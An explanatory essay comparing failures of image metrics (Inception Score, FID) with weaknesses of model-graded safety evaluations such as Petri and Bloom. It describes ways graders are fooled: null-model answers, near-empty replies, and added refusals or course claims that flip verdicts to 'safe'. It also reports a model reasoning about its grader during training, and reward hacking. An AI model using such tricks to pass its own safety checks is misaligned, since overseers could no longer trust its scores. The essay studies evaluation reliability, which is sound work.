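# What the failures of image-generation metrics predict about model-graded safety evaluations

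## How image metrics and model graders turn outputs into scores

Image generators learn from a large collection of pictures and then produce new ones. Comparing two generators is hard because there is no correct answer to check a new picture against. People can look at samples and say which they prefer, but that takes time and money, and someone looking at a few dozen pictures can't easily tell whether the generator keeps producing the same few. Researchers have therefore relied on automatic scores. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) named the Inception Score (IS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) as the two most common for generative adversarial networks (GANs), a leading kind of image generator at the time. Both scores run the pictures through a fixed neural network and reduce its outputs to one number.

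Safety testing of language models has a similar problem. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot for help making a poison, and the chatbot might refuse, give a recipe, or refuse and then give part of one. Reading tens of thousands of these free-text replies by hand is tedious, so developers give much of the reading to another model, called the grader (or "judge" in many papers). A model-graded safety evaluation is a test in which a grader decides whether each output counts as a failure. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testing tool from the research organization RAND, describes such graders as increasingly common and lists known weaknesses, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and a bias toward long answers.

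Researchers have had about ten years to find out how image metrics mislead, but model graders are newer. Whether the failures of image metrics predict anything about model graders depends on how each turns outputs into scores.

### The Inception Score

Both image scores start from the Inception network, an image classifier. It learned from ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, some as specific as "milk can" and "fox squirrel". For any picture x, the network outputs a probability for each class y, written p(y|x). Averaging those probabilities over everything the generator made gives p(y), the overall mix of classes. The Inception Score compares the two:

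IS = exp( average over pictures x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it is the sum, over all classes, of p(y|x) ln( p(y|x) / p(y) ). The sum is zero when the two sets match and grows as they become more different.

The score is meant to measure quality by rewarding pictures that are clear and varied. If a picture clearly shows one object, the classifier should put nearly all the probability on one class, and a varied generator should spread its pictures over many classes. When both hold, each picture's probabilities differ greatly from the average across all pictures, and the score goes up.

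Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog. A generator makes half cats and half dogs, and the classifier rates every cat picture 90% cat and 10% dog, and every dog picture the reverse. The overall mix is 50/50. For each picture the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368, so the score is exp(0.368), or about 1.44. A second generator makes only cats. Its overall mix is 90/10, the same as for each picture, so the divergence is zero and the score is exp(0) = 1, however good the cats look. A generator whose blurry pictures are all rated 50/50 also scores 1. The highest possible score with two classes is exp(ln 2) = 2, which requires an even split of cats and dogs and complete certainty about every picture.

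With 1,000 classes, the Inception Score must lie between 1 and 1,000. Barratt and Sharma (2018) prove this in *A Note on the Inception Score* by rewriting the logarithm of the score as H(y) − H(y|x). H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(y) is the uncertainty about a picture's class before anyone looks at the picture, and H(y|x) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(y) can't exceed ln 1000 and H(y|x) can't be negative, so the score can't exceed 1,000. The difference between them, which is the mutual information of picture and class, is never negative, so the score can't be less than 1.

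Real photographs score far below the maximum. Using one version of the network, Barratt and Sharma measured a score of about 64 for 50,000 ImageNet photographs and about 10 for 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They followed the usual procedure, which splits the pictures into ten batches, scores each batch and averages the results.

The IS formula has no term for real pictures. Barratt and Sharma illustrate the consequence with a toy case in which the "pictures" are single numbers and the real data come from two overlapping bell curves centered on −1 and 1. The generator with the best possible score outputs plus infinity and minus infinity in equal shares. It gets a perfect 2, which is higher than the score of the real data. The formula also doesn't measure variety within a class, so a generator that had memorized one picture for each ImageNet class would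 get a high IS, as Borji points out.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

FID brings the real pictures in. It skips the class probabilities and uses 2,048 numbers from a late layer of the Inception network, which place each picture at a point in what researchers call feature space. As Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, set out the calculation, it treats the points for the real pictures as if they came from a Gaussian, a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, with mean μr and covariance Σr. It does the same for the generated pictures, with μg and Σg, and then computes

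FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr( Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½ )

The first part is the squared distance between the two averages. The second compares how the two clouds of points spread out (Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix). A lower score is better, and zero means the two fitted Gaussians are identical.

With one feature instead of 2,048, the FID formula reduces to (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real photographs average 5 on this feature, with a standard deviation of 2. Generator A averages 7 with the same standard deviation, so its FID is (5 − 7)² + 0 = 4. Generator B averages 5 but makes the same picture every time, so its standard deviation is zero and its FID is 0 + (2 − 0)² = 4. The two generators get the same score even though A's average is off and B's pictures have no variety. Borji argues that both FID and IS combine quality and diversity,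 which makes them poor tools for finding out what is wrong with a generator.

FID can also mislead because it assumes that image features follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose a third generator's pictures sit at 3 half the time and at 7 the other half. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2, the same as for the real photographs, so the FID is exactly zero even if the real photographs form a single hump around 5. Betzalel and colleagues tested Inception features from five image sets for normality, and the features failed the test on all five.

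FID still became popular, which Borji attributes to its agreement with human inspection and its sensitivity to small distortions, such as slight blurring. Unlike IS, it can also detect when a generator keeps making the same kind of dog. It needs a large sample, usually more than 50,000 images, because smaller samples tend to inflate the distance.

### A model-graded safety evaluation, step by step

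Grading a language model for safety is more complicated than scoring images. Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are good examples because their workings are public and a major developer relies on them. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Anthropic transferred Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri puts a model through a wide range of situations to see what behaviors appear. Bloom measures how often one chosen behavior occurs, so it is more like an image metric.

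The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, starts from a short written description of a behavior. One built-in description covers "delusion sycophancy", in which the model goes along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of grounding the conversation in reality. A language model expands the description into a set of scenarios, each with a setting, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test. It also drafts the rubric, the grader's written instructions, which define what a score of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 or 8–10 means for that behavior. Researchers can edit all of this before the evaluation runs.

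An auditor model then plays the user in each conversation, for up to 15 turns by default, and the tested model replies. When a conversation ends, the grader reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10, with an explanation that links to the messages that support the score. It also scores how realistic the scenario was and whether the tested model showed signs of knowing that it was in a test.

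The last step is to combine the scores into one figure. In the original release of *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or higher. They ran 100 conversations per behavior for each of 16 models, repeated this three times, and used Claude Opus 4.1 as the grader. The elicitation rate depends heavily on the cutoff. For example, if ten conversations with the same model scored 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the rate would be 30% at a cutoff of 7 and 50% at a cutoff of 5.

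Petri works in much the same way but has more dimensions. The standard set in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, which runs on the UK institute's Inspect framework, has over 170 scenario descriptions, and the grader can score each conversation on all 38 dimensions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes about 4,100 audit sessions per model. A separate grader scores every transcript on each of several dozen dimensions, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. Anthropic concedes that this often makes the absolute values hard to interpret, and treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

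Simpler tests send one harmful request and look at one reply. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the tested model complied with, as judged by a grader. Developers often publish the complement, which Anthropic calls the harmless response rate. Anthropic reports 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, both without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate", the share of replies that OpenAI's safety policies allow.

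### Counting a grader's errors

A grader can miss failures and flag acceptable answers. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 harmful requests, and careful human readers decide which answers are failures.

| | Grader flags it | Grader leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable answer | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the grader flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it leaves alone, 855 out of 900, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are true failures, 80 out of 125, or 64%. The ASR is everything flagged over everything asked, 12.5%, although the true failure rate is 10%. In general,

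reported ASR = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If the same grader scores a safer model, with only 20 true failures in 1,000 answers, it flags 16 of the failures and 5% of the 980 acceptable answers, which is 49. The reported ASR is 6.5% against a true rate of 2%. Precision drops to about 25%, so most of the flagged answers are false alarms. The share of false alarms keeps growing as models get safer, even though the grader hasn't changed.

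The first model still looks worse than the second, though the gap is 6 points instead of the true 8. A grader with the same error rates for every model shrinks the differences between models but keeps their order, as long as its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. The bigger problem arises when the error rates differ between models. A third model might fail as often as the first, in 100 answers out of 1,000, but write in a style that cuts the grader's sensitivity to 50%. The grader would then flag 50 true failures and 45 acceptable answers, for an ASR of 9.5%. The third model would look three points safer than the first only because of its writing style.

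Developers choose between these errors on purpose. Anthropic describes its grading of single harmful requests as "deliberately conservative", which favors sensitivity at the risk of more false alarms. In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose that the user asked for, then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use, but the evaluation counted them as failures because of the procedural detail. In the same document, Anthropic describes a classifier for catching a model that lies about its own work during training. Its builders tuned it for high precision, so it flags only clear-cut cases and presumably misses some ambiguous ones. A low rate from this kind of grader is therefore weaker evidence that the behavior is rare than a low rate from the first kind.

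### What the two devices have in common

In both cases, a trained network stands in for human judgment, and its many outputs are combined into one number that people use to rank models. Betzalel and colleagues say the primary goal of image metrics is to compare models, and developers use graded rates the same way. Anthropic's published Bloom results list elicitation rates for delusional sycophancy of 0.88 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.02 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it called the model "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". Such comparisons give developers a reason to improve their scores by any method that works.

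Both devices also work, up to a point. To check the image scores against a known truth, Betzalel and colleagues had an existing image model produce 100,000 pictures whose exact probabilities they could calculate. They trained other generators on these pictures and measured how far each one ended up from the source. FID put roughly 85% of pairs of generators in the same order as that direct measure, and IS roughly 79% (converted from the reported rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.59). The scores can therefore separate strong generators from weak ones, but they are less reliable when two generators are close in quality. Gupta and colleagues ran a comparable test of Bloom. They used hidden instructions to give models ten odd habits, one per model, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did about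 as much.

FID describes a whole set of images, whereas a grader labels one conversation at a time, so a person can read the transcript and dispute the label. That suits safety evaluation, where one very bad answer may matter more than the average. A grader also follows written instructions. If it keeps mistaking safety advice for drug recipes, someone can rewrite the rubric the same day, but the Inception network used to compute FID can't be redirected this way. Revising a grader can also make its scores harder to compare over time. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and datasets change, and that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones.

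Model graders are also at a disadvantage because a language model can think about its grader, while an image generator can't think about the Inception network. Anthropic found that early in the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5.1, the stage of training that rewards good outputs, in most of the long coding tasks the model reasoned about how it would be graded, even though the prompts had not mentioned a grader. By the end, it did so in around 5% of the training tasks that concerned alignment and harmlessness.

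### From an image failure to a prediction

A loose resemblance between image metrics and model graders proves very little, but the cause of each image-metric failure can be tested. If a metric failed because of a feature that graders share, graders should fail in a matching way, and published safety data may show whether they do. The failure may not carry over at all if its cause is something graders lack, such as FID's Gaussian formula.

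The prediction has to be specific enough to fail, and "graders make mistakes" would survive almost any result. A more specific prediction comes from the Inception network, which learned to recognize objects but is also used to score pictures of human faces. The suspected reason it scores faces poorly is that they are unlike anything it learned from. If graders have the same problem, their sensitivity or specificity should drop when they move from the kind of answers their builders checked them on to a different kind. The prediction is confirmed if either measure drops, and contradicted if neither does in a study large enough to detect a drop. Often the effect will appear in only some graders, or be weaker than the mechanism implies, and then the prediction is confirmed only in part. If nobody has tested the prediction, it stays open.

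Measuring a grader's sensitivity requires treating human labels as the truth, and Gupta and colleagues had only 40 hand-labeled transcripts, a small sample for fine distinctions. Showing that two graders disagree requires giving both the same transcripts, because in a tool like Bloom the auditor also affects the scores. One of the ten odd habits was cheerfulness that escalated during the conversation. With the same grader throughout, the altered and normal models scored about 1 point apart on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 was the auditor, and around 6 points apart with the other auditors.

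## Noise images with near-perfect scores

A high score on a metric is weak evidence that a generator makes good images if noise images can also get near-perfect scores. Researchers have built such noise images for both IS and FID, and the two constructions exploit different parts of the calculation.

### Steering the Inception network

Barratt and Sharma started from the IS formula, in which the logarithm of the score is H(y) − H(y|x). A set of images gets a perfect score if the Inception network puts all its probability on one class for each image and all 1,000 classes come up equally often, even if the images don't look like anything.

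The network is differentiable, which means that anyone with a copy can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would change the probability of a chosen class. Barratt and Sharma used this in a short procedure:

1. Start with an image of random noise and pick a class.
2. Calculate, for every pixel, whether raising its value would raise or lower the probability of that class.
3. Move each pixel by 0.001 in the direction that raises the probability.
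4. Repeat the last two steps 100 times and output the image.
5. Begin again with fresh noise and the next class, returning to the first class after the thousandth.

The third step is x ← x + ε · sign(∇ₓ p(y = j | x)), with ε = 0.001 and j the chosen class. This is a standard way to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. After 100 steps, no pixel has changed by more than 0.1. Repeating the step drives H(y|x) toward zero, and cycling through the classes keeps H(y) at its maximum of ln 1000.

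The resulting images still looked like noise and scored 986.10 out of a possible 1,000. Barratt and Sharma then started from the outputs of an ordinary generator, a Wasserstein GAN trained on CIFAR-10, and got about 900 with pictures that looked no more natural than before. The highest published scores at the time were around 10. The two-class example of cats and dogs shows why the jump is so large. Raising the classifier's certainty about each picture from 90% to 99.9% raises the score from 1.44 to 1.98 out of 2, even though the pictures look no more like cats or dogs.

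The high score came from searching for noise images that the network happens to classify with confidence. Untouched random images would not have worked, because the network's class probabilities for them had an average entropy of 6.5 bits, out of about 10 possible, compared with 2.0 bits for ImageNet photographs.

### Matching a mean and a covariance

FID compares generated pictures with real ones, so confident classifications alone aren't enough for a good score. In *What FID Hides* (August 2026), Chen took 512 noise images of 64 × 64 pixels and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images remained unrecognizable. Lower FID is better, and the noise scored 24.7, while a separate set of real ImageNet photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference. A repeat on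 CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real pictures.

The attack is possible because a mean and a covariance don't determine a distribution's shape. The generator whose pictures sat at 3 half the time and at 7 the other half got a good FID score for the same reason. Chen proves that for every distribution with any spread, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. This can be a Gaussian if the original isn't one, and otherwise it can be built by placing points one standard deviation either side of the mean along each principal axis.

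The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is a common alternative that doesn't fit a Gaussian. It calculates a similarity for every pair of pictures and combines the averages:

KID = average similarity within the real set + average similarity within the generated set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

KID's standard similarity function is a cubic polynomial in the features, so KID depends only on their first three moments. A bell curve with the same mean and spread as the points at 3 and 7 also has the same third moment, because both are symmetric, so KID can't separate them either. They first differ in the fourth moment, which is three times as large for the bell curve when measured around the mean. In Chen's image test, KID was about 0.00001 for the real photographs and −0.00005 for the noise. Both are effectively zero (the estimate can be slightly negative), even though Chen had optimized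 the noise images only for the mean and covariance.

Two features of the experiment make the noise images' margin over real photographs less impressive. Each set had only 512 images, and two samples of real photographs that small differ a good deal by chance. Chen also optimized the noise images jointly against the same reference set used to score them, so they could match that set's chance peculiarities in a way fresh photographs could not. A larger experiment, which used constructed feature vectors instead of images, avoids this advantage. With 25,000 points on each side, a two-humped distribution with the right mean and covariance scored 2.00, and real features scored 1.99. The larger sample removes the win over real data, but FID still can't distinguish the constructed features from real ones. Chen also produced only one fixed batch of noise images, not a generator.

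Chen's statistic, which compares how closely points sit to one another within each set, easily separated the noise from the photographs, scoring the noise 17.2 and held-out real images 0.86. It used the same Inception features as FID, which means that FID's summary discarded information in those features that marked the images as abnormal. Model graders have no such summary, so this part of FID's weakness may not carry over to them. The IS attack is a closer parallel because it targeted the network's classification of each image.

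### What it predicts for graders

If a grader's verdict depends partly on features that usually accompany a good answer, someone could supply those features without a good answer. This predicts that answers with no relevant content will sometimes pass, and that restyling an answer or adding irrelevant text to it will change the verdict more often than regrading the unchanged answer does. The prediction is wrong if graders reject such answers and alterations change verdicts no more often than regrading does.

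In a safety evaluation the first part needs some care. A blank reply to a request for a poison recipe is safe, and a grader that labels it safe is right. Empty answers are a fair test only where an answer has to be good to pass, as in tests of helpfulness or mathematics. For safety grading, the counterpart of a noise image is a harmful answer that gets a "safe" label because of something irrelevant to the harm. (Answers that merely sound harmful are a separate problem, in which graders and people disagree about what counts as a failure.)

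### Answers with nothing in them

The nearest thing to a noise image in text is a "null model", a program that gives the same reply to every question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested null models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a helpfulness benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Constant replies containing only self-praise or a request for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons. Another constant reply, which exploited how the grader processes its evaluation form and was refined by an automated search, won 86.5% on the benchmark's length-adjusted measure, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model.

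The first result is as important as the second because it shows that irrelevant output received no credit on its own, just as unmodified noise received none from the Inception network. In both cases, a high score required a deliberate search.

Other graders accepted much cruder answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem by accident while training a model with a grader that compared its answers with correct ones. The training collapsed when the model's answers shrank to short stock phrases that announced a solution without giving one, which the grader kept marking correct. The researchers then gave a range of graders ten near-empty answers, either punctuation or stock openings, to five sets of questions. Averaged across all the answers and question sets, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6%, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet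 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

These averages hide large differences between question sets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on a set of general questions and 28.2% on competition mathematics. Larger graders weren't necessarily safer, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 12.6%. Ordinary validation would have missed the problem. Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many empty answers as GPT-4o, yet on 500 normal answers it agreed with human graders almost as well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

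At least one newer grader mostly lacks this weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven open graders with 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 kinds. xVerify, a much smaller grader built for checking answers, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems. Another grader accepted two of the kinds on more than 60% of problems. The first part of the prediction therefore holds for many graders, including some leading ones from 2024 and 2025, but a grader can be accurate without having this flaw.

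### The same content in a different style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) took 100 answers that people had already labeled, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Human annotators labeled the rewritten answers without seeing the old labels, and their labels matched the old ones in at least 99% of cases. Four open safety classifiers were less consistent. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, missed 12% of the unsafe answers in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 caught slightly more of the unsafe answers as stories, but also flagged more of the safe ones. Rewriting the answers as bulleted lists made almost no difference to the classifiers.

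The test had only 50 unsafe answers, so WildGuard's change amounts to five answers and HarmBench's to 12. Still, a shift the size of HarmBench's would matter in practice. HarmBench also flagged fewer safe answers when they were written as stories, 14% instead of 22%. Suppose two models each truly fail on 10% of requests, and one answers plainly while the other answers with stories. The formula for reported ASR gives 28.6% for the plain model and 19.0% for the storytelling model. Eiras and colleagues also tried to deceive the classifiers deliberately, which the stories were not designed to do, by surrounding unsafe answers with harmless text. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original answers, then classified every unsafe answer as safe.

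A grader could also learn to associate apologies with safety, because models often apologize when they refuse. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this on 11 language models acting as graders, using answers to 576 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In one test, the grader compared an answer with a copy that began with an added apology, and had to say which was safer or call it a tie, which was always the correct choice. With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, the apologetic copy's wins exceeded its losses by 97% of all comparisons. The margin was 83% with GPT-4o. Command R favored the original answer by 49%, and Command R Plus was almost neutral.

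That test exaggerates the practical effect, because the two answers differ only in the apology. In a more realistic second test, the graders compared answers from two different models, with the apology added to all of one model's answers. That model's win rate moved by up to 15 percentage points, and by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 graders. Swapping the order of the two answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Rewording an answer at greater length, which many researchers expected to help, moved win rates by 2 points at most.

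A panel of three models, chosen so that some of their biases would cancel, was steadier than most single graders, but apologies and order still affected its judgments. Agreement with human labels was again a poor guide, because the graders with the highest agreement were not reliably the ones unaffected by apologies.

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the exercise on newer graders and added the comparison with repeat-to-repeat noise that the prediction requires. The study placed fixed pieces of text before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, leaving the replies themselves unchanged. It counted a flip whenever a grader that had judged the original correctly changed its verdict. The table gives the results for the two additions with the largest effects on harmful replies: a brief refusal followed by a hypothetical framing, and a claim that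 the material is for a course.

| Grader | Flips to "safe" after added refusal | Flips to "safe" after added course claim | Inconsistent on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
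| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The results for GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric and for Llama Guard 4 confirm the prediction, with flip rates far above their noise levels. The results for the last four graders in the table contradict it for these two additions. Taking the majority of three gradings lowered GPT-4o-mini's flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Changing the rubric had a much larger effect. The general rubric already included an instruction to count a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe, but the rate fell to 1.7% with a shorter rubric that had the grader ignore tone and framing and look only for usable harmful content.

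The flips were also uneven across the models under test. The added refusal reversed 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on replies from the open model Vicuna, but only 8% of those on replies from GPT-4. Such uneven errors could change a ranking, but Zhou and colleagues couldn't show that they did, because the four models' scores were so close that chance alone changed their order.

The 19.9% may overstate the effect of style, because a refusal makes a claim about the reply and so is arguably more than style. Additions that changed only the tone, such as a disclaimer or a moralizing ending, flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's and at most 0.6% of any other language model's. A disclaimer even led Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch ten harmful replies that it had missed. The language models were also small or mid-sized, so the study doesn't show how a larger grader would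 do, such as the Claude Opus 4.1 that scored Anthropic's published Bloom results.

### Gradients and motives

Both image attacks depended on gradients. Barratt and Sharma, like Chen, had the Inception network on their own machines and could calculate how to adjust every pixel. Outsiders can't do this with a grader they can reach only through its interface, and text doesn't allow such tiny adjustments. But an attack on a grader doesn't require gradients. Zheng and colleagues only sent queries to the grader and kept the changes that worked, and most of the additions in the 2025 and 2026 safety studies were ordinary sentences that nobody had optimized. Gradients are also available for open classifiers such as Llama Guard, whose weights are public.

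The missing motive is a better objection to the analogy. Researchers made the noise images, and no ordinary generator would have drifted into them. Language models rarely drift into empty answers either. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 answers of the kinds they studied among 174,760 ordinary responses from a small Qwen model. They also worked out when training against a grader would change that. A model can learn to give an empty answer only if it already produces one now and then and the grader accepts it, so what matters is the product of the two rates:

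rewarded empty answers per step = answers per step × share that are empty × share of those the grader accepts

With 256 answers per training step, the natural rate gives fewer than 0.03 rewarded empty answers per step, even if the grader accepts every one. In the main experiments, no kind of empty answer took hold below 1.92 rewarded answers per step. Exploitation appeared only after the researchers planted empty answers in the model's earlier training, and only on hard problems, where correct answers were scarce. In all 12 runs where it occurred, the kind that took hold first had the highest product of frequency and acceptance rate, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. A grader's tendency to accept empty answers may therefore never affect a given model's score unless training has made such answers more common.

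Apologies and storytelling are different because models produce them without any incentive to mislead a grader. Developers train models to have different habits of politeness, caution and formatting, which can unintentionally shift a model's attack success rate.

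## Generators trained directly on FID

Researchers made the noise images to fool a metric. A generator trained to lower its FID would carry out the same kind of search by itself, but for years such training was impractical. Yang, Geng and colleagues (April 2026) made it practical with FD-loss, which they introduced in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. By their account, the field had already spent nearly a decade doing "gradient descent" on FID indirectly, because researchers kept whatever lowered the score. FD-loss applies gradient descent to FID directly, and some of the resulting generators score better than real photographs.

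### Turning FID into a training loss

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in many small steps to reduce a number called the loss. For each batch of outputs, the training software computes the loss and its gradient, which gives the change in each weight that would reduce the loss. Every term in the FID formula has a gradient, so FID could in principle serve as the loss.

Training directly on FID is difficult because a stable FID takes about 50,000 images, while a training batch has about 1,000. Computing gradients through 50,000 images at every step would take far too much computation. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator on FID calculated from a single batch of 1,024 images, its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

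Their solution uses many images for the statistics and only a few for the gradients:

1. Record the mean and covariance of the Inception features of the real training photographs. This happens once, and training uses no real images afterwards.
2. Have the generator make 1,024 images, and compute their features.
3. Blend the new batch into running averages of the earlier ones: μ ← 0.999 μ + 0.001 μ_batch, and M ← 0.999 M + 0.001 M_batch. M is the average product of each pair of features, and the covariance is M − μμᵀ.
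4. Compute FID from the running averages.
5. Adjust the generator's weights, treating everything from earlier batches as fixed numbers.

Suppose the real photographs average 5 on some feature and the generator's running average is 7. A batch that averages 6 moves the running average only to 6.999. But the gradient still pushes every image in the batch toward lower values, and over thousands of steps the running average falls. A second version of the method stores the features of the latest 50,000 images instead of keeping a running average, and works almost as well.

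### Scoring better than real photographs

Yang and colleagues applied FD-loss to pMF-B, a small generator that makes an image in one pass through its network, and its FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training set, score 1.68 against the same reference, so the generated images scored better than real ones. Many recent generators had already reached about 1.5 or lower without FD-loss.

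Like the noise images that scored better than real photographs on FID, the generator's images were optimized to match the reference statistics. A fresh sample of photographs matches those statistics only approximately.

To find out whether the images had really improved, Yang and colleagues calculated the same distance with other networks. The raw distances have very different scales, so they divided each one by the distance for real validation photographs:

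FDr = distance from generated images to training photographs / distance from validation photographs to training photographs

Real photographs score exactly 1 by this definition. FDr6 is the average FDr over six networks, four trained on images (Inception, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and MAE) and two trained on images paired with text (SigLIP2 and CLIP). The table shows the results of training on Inception features alone for pMF-B and JiT-H, a larger generator of a different type.

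| Network used for scoring | pMF-B before | pMF-B after | JiT-H before | JiT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.98 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 0.43 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.93 | 1.26 | 2.52 | 1.92 |
| DINOv2 | 10.13 | 7.52 | 4.28 | 5.39 |
| MAE | 13.81 | 8.51 | 5.65 | 13.21 |
| SigLIP2 | 31.03 | 26.02 | 11.91 | 20.70 |
| CLIP | 23.30 | 21.07 | 20.40 | 19.44 |
| Average (FDr6) | 13.70 | 10.81 | 7.66 | 10.18 |

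For pMF-B, the distance fell under all six networks, so the gain was at least partly real. But it was much smaller outside Inception, with the Inception distance falling by 76% and FDr6 by 21%. For JiT-H, three of the other five distances grew. FID and FDr6 diverged most for JiT-B, the smallest JiT model, where FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76 while FDr6 worsened from 15.65 to 22.48.

The JiT results don't isolate the effect of over-optimization, because the original models generate an image in 50 steps and the trained versions do it in one. When Yang and colleagues ran the mid-sized JiT model in one step without extra training, its FID was 292 and its FDr6 was 215. Training with FD-loss undid most of that degradation, and what remains could come from using fewer steps, from over-optimization, or from both.

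Training on features from other networks made FID worse. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on SigLIP2 features, FID rose from 3.31 to 7.71, while FDr6 fell to 5.85. They judged its images to have better object structure than those from the generator with the lowest FID.

They also stress-tested pMF-B by training it on Inception-based scores at 100 times the usual learning rate. IS reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs in the same setup, and FID was 2.09, still better than before this training. The images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colors, and FDr6 rose to 50.66. The score came from a search, as in the 2018 attack on IS, but this time a working generator made the images.

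Because FDr6 is also an automatic score, Yang and colleagues ran a human study, in which 17 participants cast 2,929 valid votes. In each trial, participants saw two unlabeled grids of nine images from the same class and chose the one that looked more realistic, or declared a tie. They preferred the trained models to the originals in all three generator families. However, they preferred real photographs to even the best generator in the study, whose FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs.

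The models in this study were trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together. The votes therefore show that training on several networks can improve images, but they do not show that people would prefer a generator trained on Inception alone.

### Late in training

*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) avoids the problem with the JiT comparison by following one model during training. The researchers trained JiT-B on Inception features. Between training steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception distance fell by another 29.4% while its CLIP distance rose by 8.5%, which they call "Fréchet hacking". The model generated images in one step throughout, so the number of generation steps can't explain the result. However, the result comes from one stretch of one run, and CLIP is the only outside network reported.

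In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the generator fixed and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower pMF-B's FID when added to every image. The pattern was plainly visible, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

Longer training doesn't always produce hacking. Gao and colleagues also extended an FD-loss run that used SigLIP2, Inception and MAE. The average FDr over the three networks not used in training rose only from 8.45 to 8.63, but the average over all six (FDr6) rose from 5.53 to 7.70. The average over the three training networks must therefore have risen from 2.61 to 6.77. The extra training mostly worsened the scores it was supposed to improve, which looks more like instability than hacking.

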